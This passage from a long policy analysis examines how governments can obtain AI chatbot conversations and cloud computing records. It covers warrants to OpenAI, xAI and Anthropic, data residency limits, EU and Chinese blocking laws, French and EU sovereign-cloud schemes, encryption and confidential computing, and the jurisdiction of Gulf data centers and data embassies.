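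In September 2025 prosecutors obtained a warrant that identified a ChatGPT user by prompts that had nothing to do with the crime under investigation. The warrant sought names, login details, session histories, IP addresses, payment data and other conversations, according to the Forbes report that Pfefferkorn (2025) discusses in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*. OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet.

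Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly limited, because only one account could match it. She worries about the next step, a "reverse" warrant for everyone who asked a chatbot about a certain subject. If OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can presumably find hundreds. OpenAI's policy requires investigators to unambiguously identify the accounts they want, which gives the company a reason to refuse. Such demands can grow quickly, as they did at Google, where reverse warrants for location data came to make up more than a quarter of the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored the data so that it could no longer comply.

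More conventional warrants have followed. The FBI obtained a known suspect's prompts to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. That warrant is sealed. xAI's policy is looser than OpenAI's because it mentions subpoenas, court orders and warrants without saying that content requires a warrant. In June 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan refused to cancel a warrant for the ChatGPT records of Kim, a securities fraud defendant who had objected that they would expose his defense strategy. Kim can still claim legal privilege over particular items.

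Investigators can sometimes get a user's AI conversations without going to the AI company. In another Manhattan fraud case, the government got the defendant's conversations with Anthropic's Claude from devices seized at his home, according to Akin's *Court Finds AI Platform Communications Not Protected by Privilege* (2026). A zero-retention contract would not have removed the copies on his devices.

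### How many requests the companies receive

Government requests to OpenAI rose about elevenfold between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2026.

| Company and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July to December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
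| Anthropic, July to December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

OpenAI's totals are still small for a service that about a tenth of the world's population uses every week. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed content from 84 accounts and non-content records from 307. It granted one of the ten emergency requests it received, in which police ask for data without legal process because someone's life may be at risk. Anthropic supplied data in response to both of its content requests, which covered eight accounts, and to seven of its 20 non-content requests.

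Neither company breaks these figures down by country, so they do not show how many requests crossed a border. They are also hard to compare with figures from larger rivals Microsoft and Google, whose totals combine requests for chatbot records, email and cloud files.

### What data residency covers

Many AI companies let business customers choose the region where their data is stored, an option called data residency. In November 2025 OpenAI extended this option to ten regions, including the United Arab Emirates. If the Nairobi firm bought a business plan with storage there, its conversations would be in the same country as the chips it rents.

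The promise mainly covers data at rest, meaning the stored copy. To answer a prompt, the company has to run it through a model, which may be on chips elsewhere. Microsoft, for example, sells a "global" version of its Azure AI service that stores data in the customer's chosen region but can process prompts in any region where the model runs. Customers who want processing to stay local usually have to select a different option, which isn't available for every model or in every region.

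Data residency also tends not to cover account data. OpenAI's API terms allow the company to keep account details, metadata and usage records outside the region the customer chooses.

Copies kept for abuse monitoring are another gap. AI companies commonly keep prompts for about 30 days so that software or staff can check them for misuse, and customers may need special approval to turn this off. OpenAI has required API customers to get this approval before they can use regional storage outside the United States, which reduces the problem for them but not for users of the ordinary chatbot, who have no such arrangement.

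Storing conversations in the Emirates also doesn't stop an engineer in San Francisco from opening one to investigate a fault, and that access would help show that the US company controls the data. Encrypting the stored copy with a key that only the customer holds would help protect it, but the model still needs each prompt in unencrypted form to answer it.

European users get somewhat more protection because their contract is with OpenAI's Irish company, which requires a judicially authorized order under Irish law. OpenAI's policy, in force since January 2026, requires police outside Ireland to use mutual legal assistance in most cases, although the e-Evidence Regulation now lets authorities elsewhere in the EU send orders directly to the company. American investigators can still serve legal process on the US parent if it controls the Irish company's records.

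### DeepSeek and data stored in China

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, said in its 2025 privacy policy that it stores users' personal data in China, including prompts, uploaded files, chat history, and account and device details. If the Nairobi employee switched to DeepSeek's app, the data, the company and its staff would all be in China, so Chinese officers could demand the data under Article 35 of the Data Security Law without relying on the disputed reach of the National Intelligence Law.

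An AI company in China can also pass users' records to other companies there. In April 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' prompts, without the users' consent, to a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek said it had stopped. Chinese authorities could have asked either company for the prompts while both held them.

If a US company stores the employee's conversations in Abu Dhabi, they are exposed to both the American and Emirati governments, while DeepSeek would expose them mainly to the Chinese government. But DeepSeek could not contest a demand before an independent judge, as the American company could, so it is not the safer choice. Its users do get some protection from other governments, because DeepSeek needs official Chinese approval to give their data to foreign police, so Kenyan police investigating the Mombasa fraud would have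 to ask Beijing.

The location of DeepSeek's servers matters only to people who use its own app or programming interface. DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download. If the Nairobi firm ran one on the chips it rents in Abu Dhabi, DeepSeek would receive no prompts, and the conversations would be ordinary customer files on the American cloud company's machines.

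## What blocking laws, sovereign clouds and encryption can protect

The Nairobi research firm can try to keep its files from foreign governments in three ways. It can store them in a country that bars companies from giving data to foreign authorities, choose a provider that those authorities have no power over, or encrypt the files so that the provider cannot read them. Each defense stops only some demands. None does much to hide who the firm is or how many chips it rents, because the provider has to be able to read those records.

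### Laws that forbid disclosure

Several other laws resemble the French blocking statute in the OVHcloud case. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a foreign order to hand over personal data has legal force in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty.

The article does not rule out the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad. A provider could rely on one of them to send data that might save someone's life, but would have more trouble doing so in an ordinary fraud case. In 2019 the EU's data protection authorities told the European Parliament that, outside such emergencies, they could not be certain that a CLOUD Act warrant made a disclosure lawful.

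Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU, such as engineering files or sensor readings. Providers must take adequate measures to prevent foreign governments from getting this data in breach of European law. Without an international agreement, a provider facing such a conflict may obey a foreign order only if the foreign legal system requires orders to be specific, proportionate and reasoned, lets a court review the provider's objection, and allows that court to consider interests that EU law protects.

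An American criminal warrant would probably meet these conditions, since a judge issues it for a particular account and can hear an objection based on comity. A Section 702 directive is less likely to meet them because no court approves individual targets. A demand under China's National Intelligence Law would almost certainly not meet them, since the provider cannot challenge it in court.

China's blocking law, Article 36 of the Data Security Law, bans giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. In serious cases, a company that breaks it can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and lose its business license. The maximum fine is ten times the one for refusing to cooperate with the Chinese police. Article 36 would not cover the usage log in Riyadh, but it would cover a copy at the Chinese cloud company's headquarters. It does not protect data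 from the Chinese government.

None of these laws binds an American judge. Suppose the Nairobi firm moves its files from Abu Dhabi to Frankfurt, and the FBI serves a warrant for them on the US cloud company. If the judge rejects the company's objection, the company has to break either American or European law. The European penalty could be larger, because GDPR fines can reach 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover. That would be more than $11 billion for Microsoft, based on its revenue of about $282 billion in its 2025 financial year. By comparison, the three Chinese banks that refused to hand over records in the North Korea investigation faced contempt fines of $50,000 a day each, or about $18 million a year.

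But the American penalty is much more likely. The judge who issued the order will know within weeks whether the company has obeyed it, while a European regulator may never learn of the disclosure, especially if the warrant came with a secrecy order. Ireland did fine Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States, but that case concerned routine transfers rather than disclosure under a warrant. The OVHcloud ruling suggests that foreign judges would give blocking laws more weight if European authorities punished violations more often, though providers would then be worse off.

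### Local subsidiaries and Microsoft's testimony

American providers have responded to European worries by setting up local subsidiaries, keeping data in European data centers and hiring European staff. These measures help against some foreign demands. For example, if no engineer in China can open the firm's files, Chinese officers can't get them through an engineer there. But the measures do little against a US warrant, which covers whatever the American parent controls.

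On 10 June 2025, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. Senators asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's explicit agreement. He said he could not, but added that this had never happened, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes the company's representatives as saying, "If we are compelled, we provide the data."

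The testimony drew wide attention but revealed no new American power or secret disclosure. Any US provider would have to give the same answer because of section 2713. The hearing mattered more for French politics. In *Commande publique Essentiel*, the French Senate's summary of the inquiry's findings, senators faulted the French state for failing to protect public data from large technology companies.

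### Trustees and providers without US ties

A trustee arrangement is meant to take control of customer data away from the American company. Microsoft began selling one in Germany in 2016. Its data centers there ran Microsoft's software, but T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, controlled access to customer data. Microsoft's engineers could get in only with permission from T-Systems or the customer, for a limited time and under supervision. If the FBI had served Microsoft with a warrant, the company could have argued that it had neither the right nor the practical ability to get the files.

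That argument is strong, but no court ever ruled on it. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for the German service in 2018 and closed it in 2021. The service cost more than the ordinary cloud and lacked some of its features.

France has revived the idea of having local companies run American cloud software. S3NS, a company controlled by the French defense group Thales, runs Google's cloud software in France, and Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, does the same with Microsoft's. The American companies supply the software and updates but do not operate the services. A smaller risk remains that an update could contain a backdoor, so the French operator has to inspect what it installs.

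A customer can also choose a provider with no American owner, staff, offices or customers. A US court would probably have no power over such a company, and a Section 702 directive would also be hard to enforce against it. But few large providers qualify, because most want American customers. The provider would also probably need American chips, which would give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) leverage that a court lacks.

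### France's SecNumCloud

France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, runs a scheme called SecNumCloud to certify cloud services that it considers safe from foreign legal demands. Certification lasts three years and requires annual audits, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters* (2026).

The provider must have its head office in the EU and store and process customer data there. A single shareholder from outside the EU may hold at most 24 percent of the company, and all such shareholders together may hold at most 39 percent. Any non-European company that sells technology to the provider must be unable to access customer data. The rules therefore allow American software, and S3NS obtained the qualification for its Google-based service in December 2025.

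The ownership limits would make it very hard for a US court to find that an American shareholder controls the provider's data, which is what the American test requires. They are less useful if the provider itself does business in the country making the demand. OVHcloud sells a SecNumCloud-qualified service, and its French parent still faces criminal charges in Canada. Some of the servers in that case were in Britain and Australia, so they can't have been part of the qualified service. SecNumCloud does not certify everything a company sells, so a customer has to check which service it is buying.

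### The EU's four sovereignty levels

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which would require public bodies in the EU to buy cloud services that meet one of four "Union assurance levels". The proposal scales up concepts tested in France's SecNumCloud, according to Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. The Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria for the levels, and Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) summarizes them.

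| Level | Who may control the provider | Main requirements | Likely effect on a US warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | Company, servers and customer data in the EU | None if an American parent controls the data |
| 2 | Anyone, with safeguards | Staff in the EU; measures that prevent foreign access to customer data; independent audit | Depends on how strictly auditors read "prevent" |
| 3 | EU owners, or owners from a country the Commission approves | Staff who are EU citizens | Stops it, unless the provider has its own ties to the United States or an approved American owner |
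| 4 | EU owners only | Control over all software; a stronger security certificate | Stops it, unless the provider has its own ties to the United States |

Level 2 is the hardest to interpret. A US-owned provider must show it has taken legal, technical and organizational measures to prevent foreign governments from getting customer data. An auditor who took this literally would reject any American company able to open the files. A more lenient auditor might accept a promise to challenge every order in court, but that promise would not stop a valid warrant. Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion conclude in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) that level 2 would still leave room for "sovereign cloud" arrangements with the big American providers.

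The exception at level 3 probably would not help American companies under current US law. The Commission could approve a country only if it had no measures that gave it control over a provider in conflict with Article 32 of the Data Act or that could force a provider to cut off service. The United States can order its companies to stop serving people under sanctions. Warso and Irion worry that the Commission could still approve a country under political pressure, and they want it to consult the public and publish its assessment first.

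EU countries would have to use level 2 or higher only for activities that help preserve public order, such as policing, defense and parts of health care and energy. Warso and Irion estimate that about 70 percent of public activity would stay at level 1. A public body could also buy an unrecognized service if no adequate alternative existed or if complying would be disproportionately expensive. Public bodies might use these exceptions often, since three non-EU companies hold more than 70 percent of the European cloud market.

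The proposal is better than most company promises in that it counts metadata and telemetry (automatic reports on how a service is used) as customer data that must stay in the EU. At level 2 and above, the provider would therefore have to protect usage logs from foreign access as well as the customer's files. It is less clear whether names and billing details count.

None of this is law yet. The proposal was on the agenda for an EU ministers' meeting on 1 December 2026, and EconoTimes reports that the Council, which represents the member states, aims to adopt it in the last quarter of 2027. Governments would then have a year to assess their risks and up to another year to switch providers, so the full effects might not come before late 2029. The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* (2026) reports that governments and regulated industries already consider sovereignty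 when they award cloud contracts.

### Keys that the customer holds

Nearly all cloud providers encrypt stored files, but they usually hold the keys and can decrypt a file when they receive a warrant. Many also offer "customer-managed" keys, which the customer can switch off but which stay on the provider's equipment. These protect less than the name suggests, because the provider's systems still use the key whenever they open a file.

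A key that only the customer holds is safer. If the Nairobi firm keeps its master key on a server in its own office, the system works like this:

1. The cloud service creates a separate data key for each file and encrypts the file with it.
2. The firm's server encrypts the data key with the master key, which never leaves Nairobi.
3. The service stores the encrypted file and the encrypted data key together, and erases the readable data key.
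4. To open the file later, the service has to ask the firm's server to decrypt the data key. The server can refuse.

If the FBI serves a cloud provider with a warrant and the customer's server does not decrypt the files, the provider can hand over only unreadable data. The CLOUD Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt customers' data. In Britain, however, a technical capability notice can require a company to keep that ability.

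The weak point is the fourth step. Most firms set their key server to approve routine requests automatically, because their staff open files all day. A provider under a court order could send a request that looked routine, and the firm might see nothing unusual in its records. A firm can avoid this risk by encrypting files before uploading them and never giving the service a key. The provider then can't search the files, run software on them or train a model with them, so this method suits backups but not AI work.

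### What an AI workload exposes while it runs

A model has to work on readable data to answer a prompt. While it runs, the chip's memory contains the prompt, the answer and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. During training, the memory also holds the training data. An administrator who controls the machine can normally copy all of this, even if every stored file is encrypted.

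Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor sets aside a protected area that the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read, and it encrypts the contents of ordinary memory with a key that never leaves the chip. AI chips such as Nvidia's H100 have a similar mode. The processor encrypts everything it sends to the AI chip, and the hardware blocks outside access to that chip's own memory.

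The customer also needs proof that the protection is switched on. Before the Nairobi firm sends any data, the chip produces a signed statement that identifies the software running in the protected area, a step called attestation. The firm checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the software with the version it expects. Its server in Nairobi releases the key to the data only after both checks succeed.

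If the firm ran a downloaded DeepSeek model this way in Abu Dhabi, neither the American cloud company nor its local staff could ordinarily read the conversations. A warrant served on the company would produce encrypted files. This setup is probably the best protection available for content that a customer has to process on someone else's machines.

Confidential computing is still vulnerable to physical attacks. In 2025 researchers demonstrated one called TEE.fail, in which someone with access to the machine puts a device costing less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory, extracts secret keys and fakes an attestation. Chipmakers generally do not promise protection against such attacks, so a host state that can send experts into the building is a greater threat than a foreign government that can only send the provider an order. The firm also has to trust the manufacturer's signing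 keys, and the main manufacturers, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, are all American.

Chatbots are harder to protect because the AI company chooses the software that runs in the protected area. If that software saves conversations, attestation only proves that it saves them. Apple addressed this in its Private Cloud Compute service, introduced in 2024, by designing the servers to keep no user data after a request and publishing the software for researchers to inspect. An AI company that did the same would have trouble reviewing conversations for abuse. It could run automatic checks inside the protected area, but each warning sent outside would create a new record about the user.

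Even with confidential computing, the operator can still see:

- which account rented the machines and who paid;
- how many chips the customer used, which type, and when;
- which network addresses connected to them;
- how much data went in and out, and how much power the chips drew.

These traces can reveal something about the work, because training a large model keeps many chips busy for weeks, while a chatbot produces short bursts of activity. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that an eavesdropper could often tell from the size and timing of data packets alone whether an encrypted chatbot conversation was about a chosen topic.

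### Why a registry has to stay readable

Encryption leaves most of the records in a registry of compute customers visible to the operator. Under the US export rule of November 2026, the Abu Dhabi operator has to check who owns the Nairobi firm and count its chips. It can't compare an encrypted name with an ownership database or count chips from records it can't read. The operator may encrypt the registry to keep out thieves, but it has to hold the key, so it can also decrypt the registry for a government.

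The table shows how each defense would affect a US criminal order served on the American company, or on the provider itself if it has no US ties.

| Defense | Files and prompts | Identity, ownership and usage |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking law | Gives the provider an objection that a judge can overrule | The same, if the law covers the record |
| Local subsidiary | No protection if the parent controls it | No protection if the parent controls it |
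| Independent trustee | Protected if the American company has no access | Protected only if the trustee also handles accounts and billing |
| Provider without US ties | Usually protected | Usually protected from courts, but BIS may ask for the records |
| Customer-held keys | Protected in storage | No protection |
| Confidential computing | Protected while in use | No protection |

Confidential computing could lead operators to collect more information about their customers. An operator that can't see whether a Chinese social media company is running an exempt recommender system has to rely on the company's statements, contracts and outside evidence, and a cautious operator will ask for more of all three.

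The operator could reduce the risk by holding less information. An independent verifier might inspect the Nairobi firm's ownership papers and tell the operator only that neither the firm nor its parent has its headquarters in a listed country. A demand served on the operator would then produce a certificate and a chip count instead of an ownership chart. But the verifier would still hold the papers, and its home government could demand them. It is also unclear from the rule whether BIS would accept a certificate. The operator would still have to keep the chip count linked to a particular account.

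### The American objection and the European answer

The US government regards many of these defenses as barriers to trade. In a cable dated 18 February 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to oppose laws that require companies to keep data in a particular country. According to CP24's *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026), the cable argued that such laws raise costs, weaken cybersecurity and can help governments censor people. It called parts of the GDPR "unnecessarily burdensome" and accused China of using technology projects abroad to gain access to international data. In July, according to Stanciuc's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to play down fears of a tech* (2026), another cable told diplomats to counter the idea that Washington could switch off American technology abroad.

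The cable of 23 November dealt with the CLOUD Act itself and gave diplomats until 19 December to raise it with other governments. Rubio argued that governments were using concern about the Act to support policies, such as SecNumCloud and the EU proposal, that could shut American companies out of public contracts. He told diplomats to stress that American law has safeguards such as judicial review and that many other countries claim similar powers, according to The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns as Rubio directs diplomats to defend* (2026). He also told them to reject any comparison with China, whose laws, according to the cable, give companies no due process or right of appeal.

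The charge of protectionism is partly true. The EU proposal openly aims to strengthen European providers, whose share of their home market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022. It would give bidders credit for using European technology, even where foreign access to data is not an issue. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) notes that some stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, consider the proposal discriminatory.

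But the ownership rules also serve a purpose that data location rules cannot, because a European government that wants to keep a file out of reach of a US warrant has to consider who controls the provider as well as where the file is. The Commission makes this argument in the proposal, saying that the special European versions of American cloud services do not reduce the reach of foreign law. This agrees with what Microsoft told the French Senate. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the EU wants to be able to "control the services and control the data in Europe" in critical fields, according to Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud in Sensitive Government* (2026).

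Rubio is also right that other governments have similar powers. The EU's own e-Evidence Regulation applies regardless of where data is stored, so Europeans can hardly object to that principle. They can still decide that their defense ministries should not depend on a company that another government can give orders to. The comparison with China is misleading for criminal warrants, but less so for Section 702, under which no judge approves individual targets, although providers can challenge a directive in court.

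Bert Hubert, a Dutch cloud expert and former member of the board that regulates the Dutch intelligence services, told Reuters that the previous US administration had tried to woo European customers, while the current one demands that they disregard their own privacy rules. The cables offer European governments no new limit on American access. An EU-US agreement could create one by letting providers use the CLOUD Act's statutory motion to quash, though only for content in criminal cases.

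## Who can demand records from a data center in the Gulf

The Nairobi research firm rents its chips in the Gulf, where state-backed local companies own the largest AI projects, American companies supply the chips and run some of the sites, and Chinese cloud providers compete for customers. The host state can demand records from any data center on its territory, usually with a prosecutor's approval instead of a judge's. Whether the United States or China can also demand them depends mainly on who runs the machines. Some Gulf governments and companies now offer foreigners a "data embassy", a data center that the host agrees to treat as subject to another country's law. The agreement limits the host's power to demand records, but not that of the provider's home state.

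### Who owns and runs the main sites

The largest project is the UAE-US AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the two governments announced in May 2025 with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is building it. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser, and Microsoft bought a minority stake in the company for $1.5 billion in 2024. Under the plan, OpenAI and Oracle, both American companies, will operate the first part of the campus, a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE.

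Saudi Arabia has more than 60 working data centers, and their capacity grew from 68 megawatts in 2021 to around 440 in 2025 (Diaaeddine, *Saudi Arabia's data center race*, 2026). Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain, the main state AI company, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. In May 2025 Nvidia agreed to ship the fund 18,000 advanced chips, the first stage of a plan for several hundred thousand within five years, Computer Weekly reported. The Ministry of Commerce has adopted Humain's cluster of Nvidia B300 chips (DGA Group, *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy*, 2026).

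As recently as 2018, the only cloud data center in the Middle East was in Dubai and belonged to Alibaba, a Chinese company, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Alibaba now also serves Saudi customers through a joint venture in Riyadh, whose largest shareholder is the Saudi telecom company stc. Huawei, another Chinese company, opened its own cloud region in Riyadh in 2023.

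| Site or service | Main owner | Who runs the computing service | Governments with a hold over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42 | OpenAI and Oracle | Emirates, United States |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Saudi sovereign wealth fund | Humain, with American partners on some projects | Saudi Arabia; United States through chip licenses |
| AWS in the Emirates and Bahrain | Amazon | AWS | United States and the host state |
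| Alibaba's joint venture, Riyadh | stc and partners, including Alibaba | The joint venture, on Alibaba's technology | Saudi Arabia; China through any access Alibaba has |
| Huawei Cloud, Riyadh | Huawei | Huawei | China, Saudi Arabia |

A customer therefore can't always tell from who owns a data center which governments can demand its records. If the Nairobi firm rented chips from Oracle on G42's campus, a US warrant served on Oracle would cover the firm's files, even though an Emirati company owns the site. The two Chinese services also differ in how much control the parent company has. Huawei's head office can instruct its own subsidiary, while Alibaba is a minority partner and might have to rely on whatever access its engineers have.

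### What US chip licenses require

Gulf companies need US approval to buy advanced American chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of G42 and Humain, provided they meet strict security and reporting requirements. Each company's limit is about 175 times the threshold of roughly 200 chips in the November 2026 rule on Chinese customers, so each could have many tenants whose ownership it needs to check.

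The export licenses are not public, but a 2024 program for approving foreign data centers shows what BIS, the US export control bureau, wants to know. BIS asked applicants about their owners, current and potential customers, and physical and computer security, and required them to accept visits from US officials. A license with similar terms would give the US government part of a registry of who buys computing power, without a subpoena.

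American licensing also affects what China can learn. As part of its deal with Microsoft, G42 reportedly agreed to remove Chinese equipment, which gives a Chinese supplier's engineers less reason to log in to its systems. After the chip deals of May 2025, according to EnterpriseAM, Bloomberg suggested that Saudi Arabia's proposed data embassies could let the United States control computing power in the kingdom and keep advanced military AI from China. On that view, a data embassy would bring American law into the Gulf.

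### What the Emirates can demand

Emirati prosecutors can order anyone who holds something useful to an investigation to produce it. To seize or record communications, they need the approval of the attorney general, who heads the prosecution service. That service is formally part of the judiciary, but it also runs the investigation, so no independent judge has to review the order first.

A prosecutor in Abu Dhabi could therefore order the US cloud company's local subsidiary to hand over the Nairobi firm's usage log. The 2021 cybercrime law makes it an offense to hide or tamper with digital evidence to obstruct an investigation, and a manager who deleted the log after such an order could go to prison. The law also punishes spreading rumors and some criticism of the state online, so a criminal investigation may concern conduct that is not a crime in either Kenya or the United States.

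The authorities can get different information about the same customer under telecom law, which requires the national carriers to help security agencies intercept traffic. Encryption should hide the content of the firm's connection to the data center, but a carrier can still see which network addresses connect, when, and how much data they send.

Data protection law offers little defense against these powers. The Emirates enacted a federal law in November 2021 and created the UAE Data Office to enforce it, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Middle East’s Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence and Data Security*. But the law exempts government data and personal data held by security and judicial authorities. The financial free zones in Dubai and Abu Dhabi have their own privacy rules and commercial courts. Under the Dubai zone's rules, companies should check that an official request is valid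 and proportionate and, where practicable, get written assurances about how the authority will use the data. Federal criminal law still applies in both zones, so registering in one doesn't put a cloud subsidiary beyond prosecutors' reach.

Officials may not need a legal order to get records from a state-linked operator. The UAE's national security adviser chairs G42, and an employee who received an informal request from his office would find it hard to insist on a legal order. No public evidence shows whether or how often this happens.

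### What Saudi Arabia can demand

Saudi criminal procedure law protects private communications, but the attorney general can issue a reasoned order to seize or monitor them for renewable periods of ten days. The Public Prosecution has reported directly to the king since 2017. A counterterrorism law from the same year gives it wider powers to demand records from companies.

The Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST) regulates cloud services and data centers in Saudi Arabia, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. Under the 2007 cybercrime law, the commission must give security agencies technical help with investigations. The police may therefore have the regulator's help when a provider resists them.

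The commission's cloud rules also work as a blocking law. They generally forbid providers to give customer content to third parties, including foreign governments, unless Saudi law requires it or the customer agrees. If the Ministry of State Security demanded the Nairobi firm's files through the Chinese cloud company's headquarters, the managers in Riyadh could cite this rule. But the rule would have no practical effect if an engineer in Shenzhen could open the files without the managers' help.

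Saudi Arabia has had a Personal Data Protection Law since 2021, but it allows disclosure to public bodies for security or judicial purposes. The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) enforces the law and, DGA Group notes, also oversees the National Information Center, which operates the state's data infrastructure. A customer who complained that the government had taken too much data would therefore be complaining to a body with strong ties to the government's systems.

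New rules could create more records that the Saudi state could demand. SDAIA's Responsible AI Policy, which was open for public consultation from April to June 2026, includes requirements to register AI systems. Another proposal would license auditors of personal data processing and require them to keep data in Saudi Arabia. An auditor who inspected the Chinese cloud company in Riyadh might then hold information about its customers in the country, even if the company kept its customer database elsewhere.

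### The first data embassies

Estonia set up the first data embassy under a 2017 agreement with Luxembourg. Russian cyberattacks had knocked out Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites in 2007, and Estonia wanted copies of its most important registers to survive even if it lost control of its territory. The servers are in a data center owned by the Luxembourg state, but under the agreement its officials may not enter Estonia's part without permission or seize the data. These protections are similar to those of an ordinary embassy. Monaco made a similar arrangement with Luxembourg in 2021.

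Bahrain adapted the data embassy idea for commercial customers in a 2018 law. If Bahrain has approved a foreign customer's country, that country's law governs the customer's content in a Bahraini data center, and that country's courts can order the provider to disclose it. According to *Data embassies* (Nighat, 2026), Bahrain is the only country to have passed such a law. Nighat calls Bahrain and Saudi Arabia "sovereignty-sellers" that hope to earn money and influence by hosting other countries' data, whereas Estonia was trying to protect its own.

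In January 2026 G42 also offered "digital embassies", in which a foreign government could keep data and AI systems under its own law in data centers abroad, such as those in the Emirates. India had already been exploring an arrangement with the Emirates. G42 can promise to follow a foreign customer's instructions and to keep its own staff out of the data, but only the Emirati government can exempt a building from an Emirati search, through a law or an agreement with the other state.

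### Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law

Saudi Arabia's proposal is the most detailed. CST (2025) published a draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025 and took comments until 14 May. The draft regulates data centers and hardly mentions AI, despite its title. A "hub" can be a whole data center or a physically separate part of one, and the draft defines three kinds.

| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
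|---|---|---|---|
| Whose data it holds | A foreign government's | An operator's own, or its subscribers' | The customers of a provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia |
| What has to be in place | An agreement between the two states | An agreement between the two states and one with the operator | Saudi approval of the provider and of the foreign state |
| Whose law applies | The foreign state's | The foreign state's | For customer content, the law of the state where the customer is based |
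| Protection from Saudi officials | Similar to diplomatic immunity, except in emergencies | Possibly the same, but the draft is unclear | No immunity for the provider; officials can act against harmful uses |
| Protection after termination | For the period in the agreement | For the period in the agreement | 120 days |

In the draft, a "guest country" is a state that signs an agreement for a private or extended hub. A "designated foreign state", whose law can apply in a virtual hub, needs only Saudi approval (Clyde & Co, *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction*, 2025). A virtual hub would be the easiest kind to set up for a firm like the one in Nairobi, because Kenya would not have to negotiate a treaty.

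Courts in the designated state could order the provider to preserve or disclose a customer's content. According to O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*, Saudi authorities would help enforce final orders but could intervene if the kingdom's vital interests were at risk. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* describes a further exception that would let Saudi officials act if they reasonably considered that hosting the content might be "a harmful act against the Kingdom or any other state". The phrase "or any other state" matters in a region with three competing sources of law because it extends the exception to harm against other countries. If China complained that the Nairobi firm was using its chips to study Chinese naval bases, for example, Saudi officials could treat the complaint as a reason to intervene, even though the firm had done nothing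 to Saudi Arabia.

The Council of Ministers could also end any hub arrangement to protect the kingdom's safety, national security or sovereignty, or if the kingdom no longer had diplomatic relations with the other state. The draft gives customers some time to leave. In a private or extended hub, the privileges would continue for as long as the agreement between the states provides, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025). In a virtual hub, they would continue for 120 days. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* presents this as a maximum, but Pinsent Masons reports that a termination notice could allow longer. If the council ended the Nairobi firm's arrangement on 1 March and allowed only 120 days, the firm would have until 29 June to move its files before ordinary Saudi law applied to any that remained.

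Some lawyers think the draft could make foreign data safer. Nils Rauer of Pinsent Masons believes it could let EU companies host data in Saudi Arabia under the GDPR and other EU rules without a complex procedure. European regulators might be harder to persuade, because the exceptions for security and harmful acts leave much of the decision to Saudi officials.

Saudi Arabia doesn't appear to have enacted the draft law. Digital Policy Alert's *Communications, Space, and Technology Commission closes consultation* records no step after 14 May 2025, and CMS describes the draft as not yet in force. DGA Group's list of new Saudi AI and data rules from July 2026 omits it, and Nighat still called it a draft on 27 August. If adopted, the law would take effect 60 days after publication in the official gazette. Until then, a company that sells a Saudi "data embassy" to private customers can offer them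 contract terms, but not the law's protection from Saudi prosecutors.

### Why the host's promise does not bind the provider's home state

Under international law, a treaty binds only the states that have agreed to it. An agreement between Kenya and Saudi Arabia could stop Saudi police from entering a server room in Riyadh, but it would not require an American judge to cancel a warrant or a Chinese intelligence officer to withdraw a demand. Both can instead order the provider's parent company to hand over the records.

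The Estonian arrangement largely avoids this problem because Estonia controls its own systems in a state-owned building, with no foreign cloud company holding its data. Nighat objects that the project was never fully sovereign, because Microsoft helped show it was technically feasible and Dell EMC, Ericsson and Telia supported the infrastructure. That objection is strong when the concern is suppliers withholding parts or updates, but weaker for records, since a court can't make a supplier hand over data the supplier can't read.

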